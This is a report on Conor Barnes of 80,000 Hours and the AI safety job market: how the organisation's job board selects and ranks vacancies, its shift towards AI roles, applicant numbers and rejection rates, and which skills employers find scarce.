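# Conor Barnes on the AI safety job market and how to apply for jobs in it

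## Conor Barnes and the 80,000 Hours job board

Conor Barnes runs the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. The board is a public list of hand-picked vacancies. Many are in AI safety, the technical, policy and support work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

80,000 Hours is closely tied to effective altruism (EA), a movement to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. In a review of its own work, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named it as important for their getting involved in EA, the highest share for any answer. The AI safety field overlaps with EA but is wider. Its employers include small research nonprofits, think tanks such as RAND, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and the frontier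 AI companies, which build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others). Only some of these are EA organisations, meaning they grew out of the movement or identify with it.

Barnes joined 80,000 Hours as a software engineer after working at a startup and as a library cataloguer, and their title is Job Board Product Engineer, according to the organisation's *Meet the team* page. Their views on hiring appear in comments on the EA Forum (effective altruism's main discussion site), newsletters for 80,000 Hours and a personal Substack blog. Most of the comments are replies of a few paragraphs to other people's posts, as in a February 2026 exchange about why good applicants get rejected, so the estimates in them are usually impressions. Barnes also said in a reply to one Forum user that they are not a career adviser, a job that other people at 80,000 Hours do. Their first-hand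 knowledge is of which vacancies exist and what employers ask for.

### How a vacancy reaches the board

A vacancy can qualify for the board if the job lets someone work directly on one of 80,000 Hours' priority problems, or if it builds career capital, meaning the skills, reputation, contacts and credentials that would help them do so later. Many roles do both.

According to the job board's FAQ, 80,000 Hours staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and take suggestions from experts, colleagues and outsiders. They then review each role, which normally takes less than a minute if they know the employer and the type of job. They spend longer on unfamiliar employers and doubtful roles, and sometimes ask a specialist for advice. They post the roles that pass, each with a summary of the job description written with help from a language model.

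80,000 Hours endorses the roles it lists, but not the organisations offering them. It asks readers to treat a listing as a positive sign, but not to read anything into a job's absence, because its staff miss many good jobs.

Some roles are labelled "Career development", which marks them as places to learn. Barnes gives the examples of a think tank where someone can learn about policy and a cybersecurity organisation where they can get AI security experience. When a Forum user complained about how the board presented such roles, Barnes replied that every card in the category shows the label and that the menu of problem areas explains it. 80,000 Hours also expects career capital to be a primary benefit of most junior roles, including those listed under a problem area such as AI safety, so the lack of a label doesn't guarantee that a junior role will have direct impact.

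Staff also tag vacancies by skill, such as research, policy, outreach or information security, and by experience: entry-level, junior (one to four years), mid-career (five to nine) and senior (ten or more). A vacancy can have several tags. Staff also rate vacancies internally, and the rating affects which ones visitors see first. In the "Recent Ranked" view, the software adds one to the rating and divides the result by the number of working days since publication raised to the power 1.8. After ten working days, the divisor is about 63. The "Ranked" view uses a power of 1.1, which makes the divisor only about 13. Someone who checks the board once a fortnight will probably do better with "Ranked", because a strong vacancy moves down the list quickly in "Recent Ranked".

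### The turn towards AI

In March 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Barnes explained in Forum comments that the board would keep listing jobs unrelated to AI, with a higher bar, and would display the most promising AI roles more prominently. In practice the higher bar mostly meant that his team would spend less time finding and judging borderline roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and would rely on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which researches charities. Biosecurity, nuclear security and work on building the EA movement kept their place on the board, because Barnes thought they all mattered in a world where AGI might come soon.

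Barnes went further in July 2026, announcing in 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Entry-level and junior roles in those areas stay, under slightly looser criteria, but Barnes says their main value to the board is now as training for later work on AI. The board changed because AI had progressed faster that year than Barnes had expected. They now thought it quite plausible that transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) would arrive within five years.

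Barnes considered several objections. One was that work outside AI is more tractable, which Barnes accepted as fair but not strong enough to outweigh the urgency. Another was that the board would lose its audience. Since the 2025 change, however, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on AI-relevant roles, 4% on a balance, and 8% only or mostly on other roles. That is decent evidence that the existing audience would tolerate the change, but weaker evidence about what people in general want from such a board, since 80,000 Hours had by then spent a year showing its users AI roles. Barnes also wrote "we could be wrong" and referred readers who disagreed to other boards.

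### Size

The board tripled in size between 2020 and 2024, and traffic grew faster. The vacancy and click counts below come from 80,000 Hours' 2025 review, and the last column is their ratio.

| Year | Vacancies published | Clicks on vacancies | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
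| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

The total has probably fallen since. In 2026, a colleague of Barnes put the number of new jobs at "over three thousand" a year in the 80,000 Hours newsletter *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*. That figure is rounded, not an exact count, but a drop would fit with the board becoming more selective about jobs outside AI and a few neighbouring fields.

AI roles were a minority of the board's postings for most of this period. 80,000 Hours posted an average of 63 a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. That is roughly 760 postings in 2023 and 1,260 in 2024, or about 15% and 23% of the board. Far fewer are open at any one time, since vacancies close. Barnes (2025) wrote in a September newsletter, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, that the board had more than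 300 open AI safety roles.

The best figures for late 2026 are counts by employer. On its page of featured organisations, 80,000 Hours listed 39 open roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind, 28 at OpenAI, 17 at the safety research organisation FAR AI and 15 across the whole US government. The companies that build frontier AI are thus among the largest sources of AI safety vacancies on the board.

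### Roles at frontier AI companies

The board leaves out capabilities roles, which are jobs meant to make AI systems more powerful. 80,000 Hours explained why in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), arguing that the great majority of jobs at frontier AI companies, including those in sales, marketing and operations, speed up the building of systems that could cause a catastrophe. Some safety, governance and security roles, however, may be among the best anywhere for reducing the danger.

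The job board once had a stricter rule for OpenAI than for its rivals. In mid-2024, after several safety staff had resigned and the company's restrictive exit agreements had become public, Barnes wrote that they had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. The job board stopped listing OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety and kept only those in information security and direct safety work. Barnes argued that the security jobs were worthwhile even if the company couldn't be trusted, because a reckless developer also wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and the world is better off if the models don't leak.

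The job board still appears to exclude capabilities roles, but it no longer appears to have a special rule for OpenAI. In late 2026, its entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had the same note, "AI safety, policy & security roles only". For OpenAI, this adds policy jobs to the roles Barnes allowed in 2024.

Critics want the companies off the board entirely. The Forum user Raemon argued in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve free help with recruiting. Barnes answered that listing a role doesn't endorse the employer, and several commenters replied that readers will take it as an endorsement anyway. Barnes has since said that 80,000 Hours would not list a job it thought harmful just because a well-meaning applicant might do less damage than someone else.

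### What the board's data can and cannot show

The data comes only from vacancies that employers advertised publicly and that 80,000 Hours' staff found and approved. It leaves out jobs that were never publicly advertised, that the staff missed, or that they rejected.

The board's largest gap is probably private hiring. When another Forum writer guessed that 30–50% of paid roles in the EA movement never go through an open hiring round, Barnes agreed but thought the figure depended heavily on seniority, putting it at more than 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. These estimates come from experience and cover the EA movement, not AI safety as a whole. But they fit what 80,000 Hours hears from employers, who often say they would love to hire people with decades of experience and may not advertise for them. The organisation also fills some of these jobs itself through headhunting,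 and in 2024 it carried out 129 searches, sending hiring managers lists of candidates. A small number of senior postings on the board is therefore poor evidence of low demand for senior people.

The job board's staff have become better at finding jobs, which may explain some of the 67% rise in monthly AI postings between 2023 and 2024. The board may also miss good roles in companies and governments, since 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit with many nonprofit contacts.

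Experience tags are also easy to over-read, because they show who is invited to apply, and the person hired in a competitive round may have quite different experience. A Forum post had claimed that biosecurity employers tend to select very experienced people. Barnes doubted this and counted the board's 2025 biosecurity postings by experience tag. Barnes's figures add up to 287 postings, of which 113 had only entry-level or junior tags and 60 were for senior people or a mixture of mid-career and senior people. Barnes added that the board doesn't find every opportunity and that 80,000 Hours' values shape what it posts. A commenter raised the more serious objection that nobody had checked whether the people hired matched the tags. The post's author, rjain, replied that many "junior" roles in their own search had also been open to senior candidates or had required a master's degree or a PhD.

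The board also doesn't record how many people apply. The nearest substitute is clicks per vacancy, which more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, but people may click out of curiosity. 80,000 Hours has to ask around to learn about hires. By mid-2025 it knew of 142 people who had found jobs, volunteer projects or grants through the board in 2024, and it thought it might be missing up to two thirds of the true number. Even triple that figure would be only around 430 placements in a year with 5,498 vacancies, so most of the jobs on the board presumably go to people who found them some other way.

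80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that a later survey of 91 organisations found about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of top candidates. Employers also reported more weak applicants from the board than in 2024. The 21% figure is impressive for a single website, but it excludes about half the organisations surveyed, and those that rely on the board may have been more likely to answer.

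### When another board serves better

In 2025 Barnes said that three job boards roughly divided the work: 80,000 Hours covered risks to humanity's survival, Probably Good (a separate career advice nonprofit) focused more on global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers covered animal welfare. By 2026 Probably Good's board listed more than 1,600 roles.

A newer option is the EA Opportunities Board, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement. The board used to cover internships, volunteering and part-time work, and in April 2026 it began to add full-time roles across all the movement's causes, with help from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good. In the discussion under *The EA Opportunities Board now has full time roles*, an organiser of a student group asked why anyone should still recommend the other boards. Barnes replied that someone who expects transformative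 AI in the coming years, and wants the best job in light of that, should use the 80,000 Hours board, while someone who is undecided about the timing will find more variety elsewhere.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that its job board may under-represent jobs outside the US and the UK, partly because its staff are less able to find and vet vacancies in other languages. The board also has gaps in its coverage of new organisations that its staff haven't heard of and very large employers with too many openings to review.

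## Why good applicants are rejected while employers say they need people

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, the Forum user Nick (2026) asked on 13 February why top candidates still struggle to find roles. Every new vacancy on the job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials, which didn't look to Nick like a shortage. Nick also asked why organisations weren't creating more jobs if the problems were so urgent and some organisations had plenty of money. Nick, who also posts as Nicolae, suspected that a small group gets paid to do the work while everyone else has to donate, volunteer or start their own projects. Nick wanted 80,000 Hours to say so plainly.

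Barnes replied with two explanations. First, applicants with great credentials often still don't fit the role, because it takes a particular set of skills and a lot of context, meaning working knowledge of a field's problems, organisations and arguments. Second, a problem can need more people while the organisations working on it lack the management capacity to supervise, train and coordinate new staff. Nicolae had asked whether teams stay small to avoid extra coordination and review, and Barnes thought even this understated how hard it is for them to grow.

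Barnes added that a recent blog post of theirs discussed both points further. Searches did not find the post, so the only version of the argument found is a comment of a few short paragraphs.

The general job market has a similar mismatch. *‘It feels challenging to break through’* (Munis, 2026) reported that two thirds of recruiters were finding it harder to get qualified people, while 80% of job seekers felt unprepared to find a job. The mismatch is more awkward in AI safety because, unlike most industries, it has a nonprofit urging people to join.

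### How many people apply

Barnes's Forum comments give no figure for applicants per role. The most useful numbers come from a 2025 discussion, *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, started by a job seeker, Siobhan Ball. Ball had applied for about 25 roles at EA organisations since January and wrote that each had attracted hundreds of candidates (Ball, 2025). Bella Forristal of 80,000 Hours replied with counts from five hiring rounds Forristal had run there. The last column assumes that each round ended in one hire.

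| Who gave the number | Hiring round | Applicants | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forristal | Five rounds at 80,000 Hours | 110, 91, 137, 112, 107 | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| Forristal, from memory | 80,000 Hours' record, for an adviser | About 500 | 0.2% |
| Ball | Most of the roles Ball applied for | 300 to 400 | 0.25% to 0.33% |
| Ball | A role at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker | More than 1,200 | Under 0.1% |

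Forristal's five rounds drew 557 people, so an applicant's average chance of an offer was about 1 in 111. Someone with that chance each time would have about a 20% chance of getting at least one offer from 25 applications. With 350 applicants per role, that falls to about 7%. Twenty-five rejections in a row are therefore close to what the averages predict, and are weak evidence of whether the person is any good.

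An individual's chance can differ greatly from the average. One commenter advised Ball not to put much weight on applicant numbers, guessing that at least 800 of the 1,200 Open Philanthropy applications were nonsense or very low-effort. If so, a serious applicant's chance was about 1 in 400, and someone who reached a final group of five had about a 1 in 5 chance. Another commenter, Vasco, suggested that people estimate their odds from their own record. Someone who has reached the last stage once in ten similar applications, against four other finalists, has roughly a 2% chance per application (0.1 × 0.2), well above the average in any row of the table.

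The averages can also overstate a person's chances. Someone who lacks something that every employer in the field requires has almost no chance with any application, so sending more barely helps.

Forristal doubted that all roles are this crowded. The job board had 715 vacancies at the time, and perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves part of the EA movement, so the vacancies couldn't all be getting hundreds of applicants from within it. Ball replied that the applicants came from everywhere, and asked whether any paid job on the board got very few applications. Forristal didn't know, because the employers hold that data.

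### Credentials without context

In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, the Forum user gergo (2025) described a pattern that fits Barnes's first explanation. Experienced people take an introductory course in AI safety, decide to change career, apply for very selective jobs and get rejected early, even for roles below their level of experience. One of them applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and couldn't understand why they were rejected in the first round. After going to an EA conference, they told gergo that they now understood.

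It's hard to say exactly what the person got. By context, gergo partly means familiarity with concepts, books, people and organisations, which a newcomer can study. But gergo also lists questions hiring managers ask themselves, such as whether the candidate is concerned about catastrophic risks and how much they will have to argue with the candidate about strategy. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, commented that applicants don't need to know the in-group language, people or events, but do need to take seriously both AI risk and the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon. These criteria test agreement as much as knowledge, and more reading won't help an applicant who understands the arguments but isn't convinced.

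gergo thinks people can gain context fairly quickly. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking personally, thought it could take much longer for senior jobs. Someone from venture capital might have excellent skills for grantmaking, but would still need to know the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies for reducing the risk, and who else was funding what. The places where people pick up context can be selective too. Peter Drotos, a hardware specialist who had spent 5 to 15 hours a week for two years on a career change, had felt the lack of context most when trying to get some, because 80,000 Hours' advising and some EA conferences already expected it.

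gergo expects context to matter less in hands-on technical research, information security, communications and operations than in strategy, fundraising and management. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, partly disagrees about operations, writing that organisations can hire finance and legal staff from outside the field but usually want programme managers who know it.

Zurek's review of about three years of published material on hiring also has the finding that best matches Barnes's account. Many openings for generalists (operations, management, programmes and similar roles, rather than specialist research or policy work) seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. That would explain how both sides can be telling the truth. But the evidence is thin. Zurek calls it anecdotal, had been around AI safety for only four months, and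 warns that a few organisations produced most of the material. Employers also set the expectations themselves, and nobody can tell whether those expectations are right without finding out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

Animal welfare has some harder data. Lauren, who works for the recruitment nonprofit Animal Advocacy Careers, told Ball that it had published 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024. Employers had reposted 18% of the roles it considered high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the rest, which suggests that many first attempts to fill the high-impact roles failed. But the nonprofit chose those roles, about 380 in all, partly by whether they needed a scarce skill, so some of the gap results from how it defined the group.

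Barnes's explanation also leaves out employers' mistakes. The staff member who wrote 80,000 Hours' advice to applicants admits to reading 50 bland applications in a row, being certain that some came from people who deserved an interview, and moving on because there were 500 to get through. The advice gives no statistics on such mistakes. Zurek notes that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance. Some good applicants are therefore rejected for no reason that they could discover or fix.

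### Too few people to supervise new staff

Barnes's second explanation has somewhat better evidence, at least for technical research. The evidence comes from John Teichman of MATS, a fellowship (a fixed-term training or research programme for people entering the field) that pairs new researchers with mentors. Teichman concluded from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders that organisations are extremely selective because they are short of senior researchers who can mentor and supervise junior ones. As Zurek reports the argument, an organisation with nobody free to supervise has to look for people who can contribute on their own from the start. Progress in AI makes this worse by raising the level of skill a human researcher needs to be useful.

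Barnes's two explanations, poor fit for the role and a lack of supervisors, therefore overlap. An applicant who would be excellent after a year of close supervision is a poor fit if nobody is available to supervise them. If nobody trains that applicant, the field also has one fewer senior researcher a few years later.

The number of junior people entering the field keeps growing. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, even though many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found far more senior than junior vacancies. It counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June and classed 6% (about four jobs) as accessible to early-career people, while 46% (about 32) had an explicitly senior title. The true number of junior openings is much larger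 than four, because the count covers only organisations whose vacancies software could read and keeps frontier AI companies separate.

Management capacity can grow, and some organisations have grown fast. According to Zurek, Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tripled over the same period. Zurek guesses that they couldn't have grown much faster without losing quality, but neither organisation has said so. In a career review about scaling organisations, 80,000 Hours writes that many groups working on AI plan to grow rapidly and have more philanthropic money to do it, but struggle to hire the chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and recruiting leads they need to grow. So the lack of management capacity is largely a shortage of people who can fill these roles.

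Nicolae asked Barnes a good question in reply: if coordination is what stops organisations from hiring, why don't funders put more money into middle managers, onboarding and training? Ula Zarosa, who has worked at EA charities, partly answered this in the same discussion, saying that the movement has few people who know how to scale an organisation well and that this expertise is developing slowly. Zarosa added that a charity has to stay cost-effective, so it shouldn't hire people just because they're available. These are reasons for growth to be slow, but they don't show that funders are already spending the right amount on speeding it up.

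### Jobs that never reach a job board

Employers can need people badly without advertising for them. gergo guessed that 30–50% of roles are unadvertised. Barnes split that guess by seniority, estimating more than 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. The two estimates agree if between a sixth and a half of hires are senior, which seems plausible. gergo also warned that people who apply only to open rounds cut their chances by about half. On Barnes's figures, that overstates the loss for junior applicants and understates it for senior ones.

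Some of these hires come from a closed round, in which a manager considers a few people recommended by contacts. In other cases, a volunteer becomes an employee, a short contract turns into a permanent job, or someone raises money for their own project. Open rounds cost more because they often involve several interviews and paid tests, and sometimes a trial lasting days.

80,000 Hours is now a large part of this less visible market. Its headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026, according to its own recruitment notice, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates. That quarter, hiring managers contacted about three times as many of the recommended candidates as usual. The service has helped place more than 40 people since the start of 2025. That is a modest number for so many searches, although recent ones may not have led to hires yet.

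Ball wanted organisations to hire privately more often, and to run an open round only after trying people they already knew were good. That would save staff time and spare hundreds of applicants wasted effort. Lauren disagreed, arguing that hiring through networks produces more bad hires, each of which can cost three to five times as much as a hiring round. By that estimate, even if private hiring cost nothing, it would save money only if it added fewer than about one bad hire for every three to five people hired. Ball thought private hiring would easily meet that condition, but nobody in the discussion had data to settle it. Another hiring manager objected that networks favour "people like us", whereas anyone can enter an open round. This objection seems more important to me, because the field already struggles to recruit outsiders.

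### Whether the field is short of talent

Nicolae didn't accept that any of this was a shortage. An employer with 300 good applicants picks the one who can deliver soonest with the least supervision, and great credentials stop making a difference. Employers who really lacked people would lower their standards and train new hires, as technology companies did when demand jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic.

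The comparison with technology companies is weaker than it sounds. Responding to a quotation about Google's hiring elsewhere in the discussion, Ian Turner pointed out that a company with nearly 50,000 staff can take more risk on each hire than a small nonprofit can. But Nicolae is right that high standards alone don't prove a shortage. If the first choice is only slightly better than the next few candidates, organisations could fill their jobs faster with little loss, and the shortage is partly their own doing.

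A commenter in Ball's discussion cited a survey for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who lead EA organisations. Respondents put the median difference in value between their first and second choices at $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball gave the figures no weight because only seven people had answered and they might all share the same assumptions. Another commenter reasoned that if the gap is about a third of the position's whole value, an employer should be roughly indifferent between the first choice working two thirds of the time and the second choice working full-time for the same pay. The commenter found this hard to believe for most jobs, and added that rerunning the same round with different test questions might well produce a different winner. I expect the gap is real for senior roles and much smaller than employers think for junior ones.

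Alex Parry argued in the February thread that employers are looking for the wrong thing. EA organisations say they need experienced managers and leaders, but they give so much weight to experience within the movement that someone with a couple of years of it can beat an outsider who has held far more responsibility. Parry based this on conversations with mid-career people at High Impact Professionals, a nonprofit that helps them move into such work, so it reflects the applicants' side. gergo, who is more sympathetic to employers, also expects managers to prefer a less experienced person with context to a senior newcomer they would have to argue with. If Parry is right, organisations are turning away some of the people who could expand their management capacity. Kristoffersson agreed that the field had done too much in-group hiring and had tried to recruit more widely while keeping the same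 requirement to care about the mission.

Other critics were more concerned with what 80,000 Hours tells people. Nick Laing asked whether the field needs more jobs before it needs more people, if organisations can't absorb more staff. Ebenezer Dukakis compared Barnes's answer to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The other customers won't be consoled to hear that the tacos are delicious, and they may not come back. Dukakis thought the advertising could continue but should mention the limit. A job seeker with small children and a demanding job made the same request in the thread, saying that if organisations can fill their posts with recent graduates of elite colleges, it would help to know that before applying.

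Zarosa doubted that anyone could give such a warning without putting off the rare people charities need. Forristal had raised a similar worry with Ball, that underconfident people rule themselves out of jobs they could do well. Barnes didn't reply to the critics in the February thread.

The year before, however, Barnes had argued in Ball's discussion that the problems the EA movement works on are talent-constrained, meaning held back more by a lack of suitable people than by a lack of money, even if the movement itself isn't. In Barnes's view, the world needs many more people working on catastrophic risks, animal welfare and global health, whether or not EA organisations have jobs for them, and most of the useful roles are outside those organisations.

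This position is coherent and removes the apparent contradiction Nicolae complained about. But it makes "we need more people" a claim about the world's problems, while many readers will hear it as a claim about their chances of getting a job. Lauren, whose organisation recruits for the animal movement, conceded to Ball that there weren't enough high-impact roles for all the talented people, and said the organisation had started promoting policy work and donating as well. Another commenter asked employers to publish how many people apply and to tell candidates how close they came. That would give Dukakis's customers their warning and give underconfident people at least a number to judge their chances by.

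## Which skills and roles are hard to fill

An AI safety organisation can turn away hundreds of applicants for one job and find almost nobody suitable for the next. In 2025 Barnes and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, surveyed 38 people who run organisations in the field. They asked who the organisations would be hiring in the coming years, how people could build the skills to get a job, and which qualities were hardest to find in applicants. Barnes reported the answers that September in a newsletter, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, which lists four kinds of people that employers struggle to hire:

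- people who could be great chiefs of staff
- people with policy experience
- Mandarin speakers
- European citizens with AI context

The newsletter doesn't explain the last two, but Zurek's 2026 review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suggests some reasons. Some government jobs require a particular citizenship, and people working on EU policy will probably have to live in Brussels. Zurek also lists knowledge of the Chinese AI industry among the expertise that policy work can require. Hundreds of millions of people are European citizens, and even more speak Mandarin, so the shortage is presumably of people who also know about AI safety.

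Barnes doesn't say how the 38 people were chosen, how many others were asked, or how many gave each answer, so Mandarin speakers could be on the list because of three answers or twenty. It's also unclear whether the four profiles are in order of difficulty. The survey is decent evidence that each shortage exists somewhere in the field, but it can't show how big any of them is.

### Chiefs of staff

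A chief of staff takes over work from a leader, usually the chief executive, to free up the leader's time. The job varies a lot, according to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*. Some chiefs of staff work across everything the leader does, sitting in on most meetings and managing the leader's inbox. Others take full charge of one part, such as a hiring round, public communications or a few employees. One told 80,000 Hours that they had run an important hiring round and drafted public statements, which let their chief executive concentrate on more urgent strategic questions.

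To do this with little supervision, a chief of staff has to know how the leader would handle a situation. That takes management skill, knowledge of AI safety and good strategic judgement, and few applicants have all three. The people with the most management experience are often later in their careers and have less time for courses and conferences. They also find it harder than researchers to prove their judgement, because they have no papers to show. 80,000 Hours calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because employers want to see good strategic decisions about AI safety, but people outside the field get few chances to make any.

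80,000 Hours cites two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, in which organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs, including chief of staff. The 80,000 Hours survey is probably the one by Barnes and Todd, so only the grantmaker's adds independent support. There is at least demand for chiefs of staff. In one 2026 hiring round, Coefficient Giving advertised for two, one for AI governance and policy and one for biosecurity.

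### What employers advertise for

The job board offers a much larger sample than 38 leaders, but it measures what employers advertise rather than what they struggle to find. In an unsigned March 2025 article, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, 80,000 Hours reported that monthly AI postings rose through 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025. Nonprofits posted the most jobs, except briefly in early 2024, when companies and governments overtook them. Research was the most common skill and outreach was the least common, while demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high. Most jobs were for junior or mid-career people rather than entry-level or senior people.

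Some of these trends may reflect the job board's own choices. The rise in policy jobs coincided with 80,000 Hours moving AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings, and staff who rate policy work highly may search harder for openings in it. The article also reports fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year, but Barnes had tightened the criteria for OpenAI in mid-2024, which would have reduced the count even if the company was hiring as much as before.

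A later analysis, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026), gives percentages. Barnes supplied the board's AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026, which came from 540 organisations, and Zurek counted their skill tags. A posting can have several tags, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Skill tag | All postings (3,654) | AI companies (645) | Leadership roles (349) |
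|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 15% to 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 49% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | Not given | 52% |
| Strategy | 12.2% since June 2024 | 8% | 27% |

Operations' share is given as a range because the board had no separate strategy tag until mid-2024 and put strategy jobs under operations. The raw share is 19.2%, and a rough correction for this lowers it to 15.2%.

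Many jobs need a mix of skills. Research and policy appear together in 414 postings, nearly half of those with a policy tag. Among leadership roles, 21% combine management with operations, 16% with strategy, and 15.5% with policy. Zurek concludes that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Zurek identified leadership roles by words in the title such as "chief", "head", "director" and "founder". This leaves out "research lead" and "principal scientist", which are among the senior jobs most likely to need research skills. The tags also record only a job's main skills. Zurek acknowledges that many leaders may need some technical knowledge, and believes that a significant share of people now running AI safety nonprofits are or were researchers.

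A single large employer can also distort the figures. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for 215 of the 386 postings from public institutions. A third of its jobs have a software engineering tag, compared with 12% at the other public bodies.

### Why common skills aren't always scarce

Job postings show how many jobs need a skill, but the skill's scarcity also depends on how many qualified people want those jobs. Suppose employers advertise 100 research jobs and 10 chief of staff jobs in a year, and that 500 qualified people want the research jobs while six want the chief of staff jobs. There are five qualified applicants for each research job, but at least four of the chief of staff jobs stay empty.

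Real figures show a similar but less clear pattern. Zurek's data has about 520 research postings and 690 other postings a year. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are due to finish research fellowships in 2026, or four or five per research posting. In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates estimated in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that fellowships for non-research roles would produce only about 300 people that year, or fewer than one for every two postings. This comparison is crude because many fellows aren't ready for the research jobs on offer, and many engineers and security specialists come from ordinary careers without doing a fellowship.

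Topaz and colleagues also estimate that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often get hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. They base this on their own experience and on anecdotes from organisations they know. They were launching a training programme for generalists in the same post, so they had a reason to stress the gap.

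Posting counts can mislead in other ways too. An employer that can't fill a job may advertise it again, which makes a scarce skill look common. Another may give up and promote someone internally, so the shortage never appears on the board. Two of the four profiles in Barnes's survey can't appear in Zurek's table because the board has no skill tag for speaking Mandarin or being a European citizen.

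Many vacancies probably call for policy experience that few applicants have. In its late-2025 interviews, MATS Research found that governance mainly lacked people who combined knowledge of policy with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. Only a few of the interviews were about governance, but this finding matches what Barnes and Todd heard.

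### Information security at AI companies

In Zurek's analysis, information security accounts for 49% of postings from AI companies, compared with about 12% of postings from all other employers.

The board's listing policy probably explains much of the difference. The board lists security jobs at these companies but leaves out jobs that make AI more capable. If a company had 500 openings, with 25 in security, 25 in safety and policy, and 450 in building and selling its products, the board would list 50 of them. Half of those would be security jobs, even though security makes up 5% of the company's openings. For a time, the board listed only security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI, which would have raised security's share further.

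The same policy lowers the share of research jobs on the board, because AI companies also hire researchers to improve their models and the board excludes those jobs. Zurek tells job seekers that most positions at AI companies don't require research skills, but this is only true of the positions the board lists.

The 314 security postings are still real jobs, and there may well be a shortage of people to fill them. According to Zurek's review, respondents to a 2023 survey often named information security experts as particularly needed, and very few programmes train people in AI security. Zurek is unsure how long the need will last, because AI models are becoming much better at cybersecurity.

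### How much experience employers want

Barnes concluded from the survey that people don't need ten or more years of experience, or a niche skill set, to contribute. Several respondents said that talent, or one to three years building a relevant skill, could be enough for jobs outside technical research once someone had taken a course or fellowship. Barnes thought one to three years was also plenty for policy.

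The full breakdown of biosecurity vacancies that Barnes posted seems to point the same way, although it concerns a different field.

| Experience tag | Biosecurity postings, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Entry-level | 32 |
| Entry-level and junior | 12 |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 |
| Junior and mid-career | 31 |
| Mid-career (5–9 years) | 73 |
| Mid-career and senior | 20 |
| Senior (10+ years) | 40 |
| Multiple levels | 10 |

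The first three rows make up 39% of the 287 postings. Only 40 postings, or 14%, required at least ten years' experience.

However, rjain doubted that a young person without a PhD could compete for more than five or ten of the entry-level positions then listed, even if they were allowed to apply for more. Besides the junior roles that were also open to senior people or required a higher degree, rjain had found many that were only part-time projects, chances to test one's fit, or forms for registering interest.

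Counts like this will also become harder to compare over time. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in three areas outside AI, so a count across the whole board will now show a larger share of junior jobs even if employers' hiring hasn't changed.

In June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot classed 6% of roles as open to early-career people and 46% as senior, but its method is too crude for these figures to be strong evidence against Barnes. According to *Method & limitations* (2026), software classifies jobs mainly by words in their titles. It counts any "manager" or "lead" as senior, and gives a plain "research engineer" no level unless the description asks for two years' experience or less. About half of the 69 roles have neither an entry-level nor a senior label, and some of them may suit beginners, so the true early-career share could be anywhere from 6% to more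 than 50%.

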